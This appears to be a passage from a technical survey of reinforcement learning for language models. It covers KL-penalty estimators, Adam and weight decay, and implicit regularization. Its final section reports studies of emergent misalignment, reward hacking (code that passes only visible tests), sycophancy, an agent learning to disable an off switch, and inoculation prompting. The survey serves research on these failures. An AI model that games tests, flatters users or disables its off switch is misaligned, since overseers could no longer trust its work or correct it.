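Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and drew fresh samples for every update.

With k3 in the reward, both models partly or completely collapsed at every β, as expected from a penalty that can push the policy away from the reference. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Since this term's average gradient is zero, the likely cause is the noise it adds. Liu and colleagues saw no such instability when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with k1 in the loss at β = 0.5. Their training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty, which is also consistent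 with a zero average gradient.

Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss gave stable training. At β = 0.05, Shah's team found that k1 in the reward led to higher accuracy, by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β doesn't give the two penalties the same strength. In the two-response example, the gradient towards the reference is 0.300 for k3 in the loss and 0.222 for k1 in the reward. Raising β lowered accuracy with both, so some of k1's advantage could come from its weaker pull. But another test supports the gradient explanation. Qwen did better when either estimator was in both the reward and the loss, which gives the right gradient, than when k3 was in the loss alone.

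Shah and colleagues also measured how the trained Qwen models differed from the original. The forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. The first result is expected mathematically, because the k3 term follows the forward KL's gradient at each token. They say that neither measurement explains the difference in accuracy.

Liu's team compared k2 and k3 in the loss, again at β = 0.5. With k2, the model stayed closer to the reference, kept slightly more entropy and had steadier rewards. This agrees with the estimators' coefficients, since k3 gives a weaker pull back toward the reference when a response is much more likely under the policy than under the reference.

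Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah's team about where best to place the KL penalty. They find that a penalty on whole responses doesn't help for long reasoning, where the reward is reliable. They recommend a per-token penalty in the loss, even though it omits part of the gradient. Response length may explain some of the disagreement. Shah's team limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, and in a longer response each token's update includes a sum of many more noisy terms.

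The penalty can also stabilize training on old samples. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on arithmetic puzzles while the sampler used parameters from several updates earlier. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, with a β of only 0.005.

### Recipes with a moving reference or no penalty

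Published recipes differ on whether and how to use a KL penalty. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 method for training models to follow instructions, put k1 in the reward, while DeepSeek-R1 followed GRPO and put k3 in the loss. DAPO, the GRPO variant that raised PPO's upper clip limit, has no KL term. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, an open training library, appears to have removed its earlier KL loss. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, puts k2 in the loss and regularly replaces the reference with a newer copy of the model.

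Results on leaving out the penalty are mixed. Shah's team got their best results without one when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. Yao's team found that the ordinary penalty in the loss helped their 4-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt their largest one. Reinforcement learning often moves a model only a short distance even without a penalty, which may be why omitting it does less damage than the theory of the best policy suggests.

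With no penalty (β = 0) and a reward of 1 for every correct answer, any policy that always answers correctly maximizes the written objective, whether it keeps the original model's variety or always gives the same solution. The outcome then depends on the training procedure, including effects such as the loss of entropy from clipping. With a very small penalty, π* would instead be close to the reference policy's distribution over correct answers, and it approaches that distribution as β approaches 0.

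Replacing the reference during training also changes what the penalty does. If training reaches π* and then starts again with π* as the reference, the next best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)e^(2r(y)/β)

which is the result of a single run with half the β. After ten such rounds, the effective β is a tenth of the one in the code. A recipe with regular resets can therefore move a model as far as one with a much weaker penalty.

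Zhang and Ba continuously update the reference to a moving average of the model's recent parameters, much like BYOL's target network. Training can settle only when this average matches the model, where the KL gradient is zero. The penalty therefore affects the path of training, but the points where it can settle are determined by the reward alone. With this reference and a more precise estimate of the per-token KL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO.

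## Adam, weight decay and step size

After computing the correct gradient, a training program still has to turn it into a step. Most language model training does this with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient separately. This rescaling can cancel developers' choices in the loss, such as the size of a reward. Even plain gradient descent departs slightly from the path its loss defines, because its steps have a finite size.

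### Adam and the size of rewards

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then takes the step

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the steps so far. These corrections are needed because both averages start at zero. The average m is the optimizer's momentum, and β₁ is usually 0.9. The constant ε prevents division by zero. (β₁, β₂ and ε are unrelated to the KL coefficient and the clip limit.)

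On the first step m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so a parameter moves by almost exactly η whether its gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. Later steps don't depend on the overall gradient scale either, because making every gradient 10 times as large also makes m̂ and √v̂ 10 times as large, which leaves their ratio the same.

Fontana and colleagues apply this to GRPO in their Proposition 2. Without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies every gradient by that constant, and Adam cancels the constant. With a KL penalty, the constant multiplies only the reward's part of the gradient, which changes the balance between the reward and the penalty. Multiplying the rewards by 5 then has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by 5. In the earlier example where the reference policy gave a good response 10% of the time, that would raise the response's optimal probability from 45% to 99.96%.

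The proposition treats the weights in the loss as fixed. The original GRPO divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, so scaling the rewards changes neither the gradient that reaches Adam nor the balance with the KL penalty. The warning about KL penalties applies to versions such as Dr. GRPO, which skip this division.

Adam cancels the gradient's scale only if ε is much smaller than √v̂. PyTorch's default ε is 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning programs use 10⁻⁵. If √v̂ is 10⁻⁷, doubling the rewards lengthens the steps by about 5% with the smaller ε and about 98% with the larger one. Fontana and colleagues note that papers often don't report ε.

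Adam also enlarges noise. If a parameter's gradients are independent and average zero, its typical step is about 0.23η at β₁ = 0.9, however small the gradients are. Shrinking a random reward therefore wouldn't make it safer to train on. Adam cancels only a factor that all recent gradients share, so differences within a batch remain. For example, GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts still affects the direction of the update.

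### Does reinforcement learning need Adam?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained three models on mathematics with GRPO and four optimizers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) subtracts a multiple of the batch gradient, and RMSProp is Adam without momentum. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens:

| Model | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
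|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 71.1% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6% | 28.4% | 27.9% | 29.6% |

No optimizer was consistently better, although researchers have long considered SGD unsuitable for training large language models. But in Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding the weights would otherwise erase.

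They expected Adam's rescaling to matter less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because √v varied 22 times less across parameters. But gradients were also smaller overall in reinforcement learning, and Adam cancels overall size, so the relevant measure is how much √v varies relative to its average. RMSProp changed over 1,000 times as many weights in Qwen3-8B as SGD did, which suggests the rescaling still had a large effect on the parameters, even if not on the scores.

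### Momentum after clipping

When PPO's clip sets a token's gradient to zero, momentum can keep moving the policy in the same direction, as Fontana and colleagues show in their Proposition 3. If the whole gradient becomes zero, m shrinks by a factor of β₁ at each step and √v by a factor of √β₂, so late in training each step is β₁/√β₂ times the size of the previous one. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which Fontana and colleagues give as typical values, this factor is about 0.92. The first four steps after clipping together move the parameters 3.3 times as far as the last step before clipping, and the fifth is still about 67% as large as that step.

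These figures come from the update formula, not from a training run, and they describe an extreme case. Clipping usually affects only a small fraction of tokens, and the others continue to supply gradients. The calculation also assumes that earlier gradients pointed consistently towards the clip limit. Mukherjee's team found that momentum and the next gradient were almost unrelated in reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. Gradients from successive steps on the same batch would probably be more closely aligned.

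Momentum gave no consistent benefit in Mukherjee's experiments, possibly because the usual coefficient is too low. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy that chooses among complete responses. As the policy approaches the optimum, its exact gradients shrink but keep the same direction, so averaging in older, larger gradients speeds up training. With a coefficient of 0.9, momentum mostly covers the last ten or so steps. If the steps are small, the gradient hardly changes over that time, and the benefit is smaller than the random variation between runs. In a simulation with 4,096 steps, the average benefit was about 5% of its standard deviation with a coefficient of 0.9 and 3.8 times its standard deviation with a coefficient of about 0.999.

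They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW. After 150 steps, average accuracy was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with β₁ = 0.9 and 46.1% with β₁ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. At the highest β₁, m̂ is practically the plain average of every gradient since training began, so at step 150 the first batch counts as much as the latest. Clipping therefore slows the policy least, and only slightly, at the setting with the best accuracy. If the whole gradient became zero at step 150, with β₂ = 0.999, the next step would still be more than 99% as large as the previous one.

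### Weight decay outside the loss

Developers often discourage large weights by adding a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss, called an L2 penalty. Its gradient is λθ, so gradient descent becomes

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

The L2 penalty is therefore the same as weight decay here, since both shrink every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the two differ under Adam, though common software called the L2 penalty "weight decay". Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂, as it does the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with λ = 0.01 and gradients that average zero but have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The L2 penalty shrinks the second weight about ten times as fast as the first, whereas weight decay shrinks both equally.

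Their optimizer, AdamW, applies the shrinking separately:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Adam with decoupled weight decay generalized substantially better than Adam with an L2 penalty on image classification. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two kinds of regularization also stop being equivalent when momentum is added to SGD.

AdamW's weight decay isn't in the written loss, and it acts as a limit on the size of each weight rather than as an L2 penalty. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when every step uses all the training data, it converges to a minimum of the original loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If the loss has several minima, AdamW may only reach a point where no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order. The proof requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and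 step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum.

The limit of 1/λ arises because a steady gradient makes m̂/√v̂ equal to 1 or −1, whatever its size. The decay term λθ balances this when θ is 1/λ or −1/λ. For the loss ½(θ − 3)², the two methods lead to these values of θ:

| λ | Adam with an L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, so AdamW's decay has no effect on the final value. Multiplying the loss by 100 would bring the L2 results to almost 3 but leave AdamW's unchanged. For the same reason, rescaling the reward would change its balance with an L2 penalty but not with AdamW's weight decay.

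Real training uses noisy batches, so weight decay can have a substantial effect well below the limit. If √v̂ stays nearly constant, the average step is zero when the average gradient equals −λ√v̂θ. That is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus ½λ√v̂θ², an L2 penalty that is stronger for weights with noisier gradients. In the example with λ = 0.1, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 5 would move the resting point from 3 to about 2. Theorems that assume training without noise can therefore leave out much of the effect of weight decay in practice.

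### What a finite step adds

With very small steps, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow, on which the parameters change at the rate −∇L. With larger steps, it leaves this path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated a modified loss whose gradient flow is closer to the actual steps.

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L. Over a time η, gradient flow takes θ to approximately

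θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent goes to θ − η∇L, without the last term. To match it, the flow must follow a modified loss M whose gradient cancels that term:

∇M = ∇L + ½ηH∇L

Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this gives

M = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, and this penalty grows with the step size. The penalty describes how gradient descent differs from gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that gradient descent does not differ at all from its own written step, −η∇L.

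The loss L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature, provides an exact check. Gradient flow shrinks x at the rate S, and flow on the modified loss shrinks it at the rate S + ½ηS². Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step, which corresponds to a rate of −log(1 − ηS)/η. For η = 0.1:

| Curvature S | Gradient flow | Modified loss | Actual gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.054 |
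| 4 | 4 | 4.80 | 5.108 |

The correction accounts for 93% of the difference at S = 1 but only 72% at S = 4. It fails completely above S = 10, where x changes sign at every step, which a smooth path in one dimension can't do.

The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move any minimum of the loss. Barrett and Dherin also show that it doesn't help training escape from a local minimum. It can influence the result only by changing the path training takes, which matters when there are many equally good minima.

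Their two-parameter example has such a set of minima. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 ends at about (1.83, 0.55). The larger steps lead to a minimum with a smaller weight norm, where the loss surface is flatter. But reaching a different minimum need not change the model's behavior. If the model multiplies its input by ab, both solutions give the same output for every input because ab = 1 in each.

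Barrett and Dherin found that larger step sizes led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy in image classifiers. Adding the slope penalty to the loss explicitly also raised accuracy, which is evidence that the penalty itself helps. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to training on small batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended it to Adam and RMSProp.

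### The edge of stability

On the loss ½Sx², gradient descent with step size η diverges when S exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. When a neural network is trained, its sharpness (the curvature in the most curved direction) usually rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays near it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

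Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the parameters swing back and forth by a distance x along the most curved direction. Averaged over the swings, the gradient is approximately

∇L + ½x²∇S

where S is now the sharpness at the center of the swings. The second term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow, this push strengthens, and the sharpness falls until the swings shrink again.

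The central flow is a smooth path that leaves out the swings but keeps their average effect:

w′ = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The variance of the swings, σ², is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes whatever value stops it from rising further. Training therefore descends the original loss within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A larger step size makes that region smaller, so the step size affects where training can go as well as how fast it moves. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². The gradient flow path ends at a sharpness of 4.47, so training with a step size above about 0.45 would not settle there.

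In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness reached this limit after about 2,900 steps. From then on, gradient descent moved steadily away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow, which also predicted the size of the swings in up to three directions at once. The reported loss exceeded the central flow's loss by about σ²/η for each swinging direction. The central flow's loss never rises, so it shows progress that is hard to see in the reported loss.

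The central flow made accurate predictions for several kinds of network. It was less accurate with very large steps and after large spikes in the loss, and these inaccuracies were more common with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. The derivation is informal, and the experiments used all the training data at every step. Barrett and Dherin's correction slightly improved predictions before training reached the edge of stability, but failed once it did. Cohen's team also derived central flows for RMSProp, which steers towards regions of lower curvature where it can take larger steps.

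### Optimizers and the solutions they find

Different optimizers can find solutions that compute different functions, unlike the two solutions with ab = 1. In the earlier model that predicts au + bv, Adam can cause this by removing the difference in size between the gradients for a and b. Suppose the only training example is u = 2, v = 1 with target 5. Starting from (a, b) = (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (2, 1), while Adam moves both parameters equally and ends at (5/3, 5/3).

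Pascanu and colleagues give small-scale evidence that the choice of optimizer affects what a network retains. They compared Adam with Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales combinations of weights instead of each weight separately. A network learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing earlier digits again. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. After training with Shampoo, it retained some of its accuracy on earlier pairs, and its internal representations of different digits overlapped less. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference.

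An optimizer can also favor sparse solutions, in which most weights are near zero. Power-propagation replaces each weight with a power of another parameter, which makes the gradient very small when the weight is near zero. Small weights then stay small unless the task requires them to grow. Ordinary Adam largely defeats this method because it enlarges those small gradients. Pascanu's team propose leaving the model unchanged and having the optimizer scale each step by a power of the weight's size. They acknowledge that changing the model can often have the same effect as changing the optimizer.

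The evidence on Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, is mostly theoretical. Muon equalizes the singular values of each matrix's update, which are the amounts by which the update stretches different directions. Shampoo without its running averages produces the same kind of update, so Muon might also reduce forgetting, but Pascanu and colleagues did not test it. Xie and Li's argument covers a family of optimizers that includes Muon without momentum. If this version converges with weight decay, it solves a problem in which no weight matrix can stretch any input by more than a factor of 1/λ, whereas AdamW limits individual weights. Wang and colleagues also cite Fan and others (2026) on Muon's failures in reinforcement learning.

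None of these experiments tested what a language model tends to do outside its training tasks. The closest evidence is in Mukherjee's results for Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after training on mathematics:

| Response limit | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 tokens | 21.2% | 20.7% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 38.4% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 40.4% |

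With the shorter limit, the two optimizers that rescale gradients, AdamW and RMSProp, did worse than the two that don't. The difference nearly disappeared with the longer limit, so those two optimizers' models may have written longer answers and reached the shorter limit more often. The pattern did not appear in the two larger models, so it may not be a general effect of the optimizer.

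## Experiments where the same reward produced different tendencies

Researchers have to look at what a model does outside its training tasks to learn about its goals. The most useful experiments compare models that earned the same reward, or solved the same task equally well, but behaved differently elsewhere.

The same reward can produce different tendencies for two reasons. The update rule may change the effective objective, as in the experiments on modified actions, where some algorithms learned to disable an off switch and others learned to leave it alone. Or several goals may earn the same reward throughout training. In that case, even an exact gradient does not favor one goal over another, and something other than the reward determines which one the model acquires. Correcting the update rule would help only in the first case.

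### One reward, two goals

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. In test levels with the coin in random places, the agents still moved skillfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the right end.

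Suppose an agent heads for the coin with probability x and for the right end otherwise, and that it misses any coin that isn't at the end. If a fraction q of the training levels have the coin somewhere else, the expected reward is

10(1 − q(1 − x))

and its slope in x is 10q. When q = 0, every value of x earns 10 and the gradient is zero, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either goal. When q = 0.02 the slope is 0.2, which is small but always favors the coin.

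Agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins in the rest of it.

The calculation doesn't explain why agents learned to run right instead of looking for coins. Running right may be easier to learn. As with the optimizer-dependent solutions in the last section, which one they learn must depend on the network, its starting parameters or the path of training. More data can also change which one they learn, even without any new reward. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward pursued the coin.

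### Staying close to the original model

A language model can usually answer a question correctly in many ways, and a reward for correctness doesn't determine which of them it learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of reaching the same success rate. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses from another source, and the other was GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

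They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs with different settings, so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

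GRPO improved the new skill and left scores on the old tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved the skill but lowered those scores. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the team used a small network that they could train to convergence. It had to name a digit of the right parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained:

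| Difference from the original network | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Size of the weight changes (three measures) | 34–58% |

In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The weak result for weight changes is relevant to the comparison of AdamW and SGD, which reached similar scores despite changing very different numbers of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed few weights only because 16-bit rounding erased small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, and performance was identical.

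GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two main ways: it samples from the current model, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To separate these, the team trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current model | No | Little |
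| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes | More |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | No | More |

SimPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The source of the responses mattered, but learning from wrong answers made little difference. GRPO and REINFORCE also increase different functions of the success rate, so this difference in effective objective did not matter much here either.

A small example shows why sampling has this effect. Suppose a network shown an even digit answers 4 with probability 40%, 8 with probability 10% and 3 with probability 50%. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling gives 80% for 4 and 20% for 8. This policy has the smallest reverse KL from the original of any policy that is always correct, at log 2, or about 0.69. Supervised training on examples always labeled 8 produces an equally accurate policy whose reverse KL is log 10, or about 2.30.

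Shenfeld's team prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest correct policy. They treat training as a series of projections like the one in this example, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the average policy gradient at first raises the score of 4 four times as fast as the score of 8. With small steps, about 97% of the correct answers are 4 by the time accuracy reaches 99%, compared with 80% in the closest policy. The trained network is still much closer to the original than a network that always answers 8.

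Two further experiments show that on-policy sampling matters because of the policy it leads to. When the team trained the small network on supervised examples chosen to keep it as close as possible to the original network, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. When they instead used examples generated by a network trained with reinforcement learning, supervised training matched reinforcement learning's balance of learning and forgetting. So the source of the training responses determined which correct policy the network learned, since the reward did not distinguish between them.

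These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning on a narrow task changes unrelated behavior less than supervised training on arbitrary correct answers does. However, the experiments measured skills, and how desirable it is to stay close to the original model depends on how that model behaves.

### Changing only the instructions

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, two teams reduced this kind of spread by asking for the bad behavior in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterward, a method they call inoculation prompting.

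*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested the method on harmless traits. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to math questions, half in Spanish and half in French, and then used Spanish about 60% of the time when answering other questions. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added to only the Spanish training examples, the trained model reliably answered in French without the instruction.

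They then fine-tuned models on insecure code, on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Each dataset caused emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated it in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the insecure code had no such effect.

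Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To illustrate, let the log-odds of the bad behavior be g without the instruction and g + c with it, and suppose that training changes only g. At the start, the model misbehaves 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it, so g is −4.6 and c is 7.5.

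If the training examples lack the instruction, g must rise to 4.6 for the behavior's probability to reach 99%, and the finished model misbehaves 99% of the time. If they include it, g has to rise by only 1.7, and the finished model misbehaves 5% of the time when nobody asks it to. But continuing training until the probability with the instruction reaches 99.99% would raise that 5% to 84%.

In both runs, the update follows the gradient of the written loss. The same responses are consistent with either always misbehaving or misbehaving when asked, and the instruction makes the second tendency easier to learn.

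In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings, including writing code that passes only the visible test and agreeing with users who are wrong. The method reduced the bad behavior in all four with little loss of skill. With two of the four instructions they tried for code, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a reward hack.

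In the calculation, a larger c gives more protection. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow the instructions at all. In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the protection, as the calculation predicts. The method can be sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

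Inoculated models can still show the tendency under other conditions. Wichers' team tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave on request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. Testing with only the standard prompt can therefore overstate the improvement.

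Both inoculation papers used supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to discover the bad behavior itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in Anthropic's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Changing only the instructions during training changed how much the models misbehaved in those tests.

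Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, with mixed results. They rewarded models for passing tests that had three known flaws. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times with different instructions, some forbidding cheating and others allowing or requesting it. The model learned to cheat every time, soonest when asked to. The effect on misalignment was less clear than in Anthropic's study, and the highest rates on two of the misalignment evaluations came from runs with inoculation prompts.

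The data a model was trained on before reinforcement learning may matter more. The same Olmo model had an overall misalignment score of 4.0% when its prompt described the flaws, and scores of 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs where it had learned about them from synthetic documents. All three runs had the same reward for passing tests and no KL penalty, but they started from different versions of the model, so the documents may not account for the whole difference.

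### Comparing training methods directly

Few published studies vary the algorithm, estimator or optimizer and then measure values or misalignment, and most of those also change the written loss. The random-reward experiments come closer to isolating the update rule, but they mainly measured accuracy.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training on human or artificial preferences: PPO with a fitted scoring model and a KL penalty, and SimPO and DPO (direct preference optimization), both of which train directly on pairs of responses. The team asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer's stance on the topic was supportive, opposed or neutral.

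In their most controlled test, each pair contained one supportive and one opposing response, and the supportive one was always preferred. They also trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which the two responses seldom differ in values. On immigration, the probability of a supportive answer changed by these amounts:

| Training data | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive response always preferred | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
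| UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.02 |

Different methods therefore produced different expressed values from the same preferences, but which method changed the model most depended on the data. DPO changed it the most in the first test and the least in the second.

The cause is hard to identify because the three written losses differ. With the same β, enough data and complete training, PPO and DPO should in principle both lead to π*, the best policy under a KL penalty, since DPO's loss comes from rearranging the formula for π*. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change in the model's values under PPO to its KL penalty, and the values did shift more when they lowered β. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the strength of the penalty and from how far training went.

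Earlier training had a larger and faster effect on values than ordinary preference data did. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in one model, while Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised it by 0.01. Similarly, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2026 that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on tests of safety and reward hacking. If this holds for other models, the details of the reinforcement learning update may have limited influence on such behavior in current systems.

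*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) compared three ways of training a student model to imitate a misaligned teacher, using harmless prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned from text the teacher had written. In off-policy distillation, it learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token of that text. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored its tokens. The student became misaligned in all three cases, least with supervised fine-tuning and about equally with the other two.

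Sampling from the student's own outputs therefore didn't protect the student from forgetting, even though it limited forgetting in Shenfeld's experiments. When the reward is for correct answers, any correct policy can earn full reward, including one near the original, whereas training on a teacher's scores moves the student towards one particular policy.

The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation may also test the effect of estimating the gradient from sampled tokens. If distillation minimizes the forward KL and the text consists of unfiltered samples from the teacher, the two methods have the same average gradient, because a sampled token is a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities. The difference in misalignment would then come from noise, limited data or training settings rather than a change in the effective objective.

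In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying only the learning-rate schedule. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to try to reach a different solution. They looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite an equal or lower training loss. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they used more test questions. In most of their comparisons, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

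The length of training has a clearer effect on a model's tendencies. Schreiber and Goldstein found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping 93% of task performance on average, but with medical training data, stopping early prevented the misalignment from spreading to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

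The AISI team also varied the KL penalty while keeping the reward for passing tests the same. In the original study, the overall misalignment score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02. For a 32-billion-parameter version with one style of prompt, the score was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with β = 0.1.

A follow-up by UK AISI found that the penalty also affected how well the model's written reasoning matched its actions. Models whose reasoning matched their actions had about three times the misalignment rate of the others, both without a penalty and with a penalty plus a separate reward for accurate reasoning. The penalty's effect on misalignment therefore probably depends on how it affects the reasoning. The objective itself changed in these experiments, although the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the loss.

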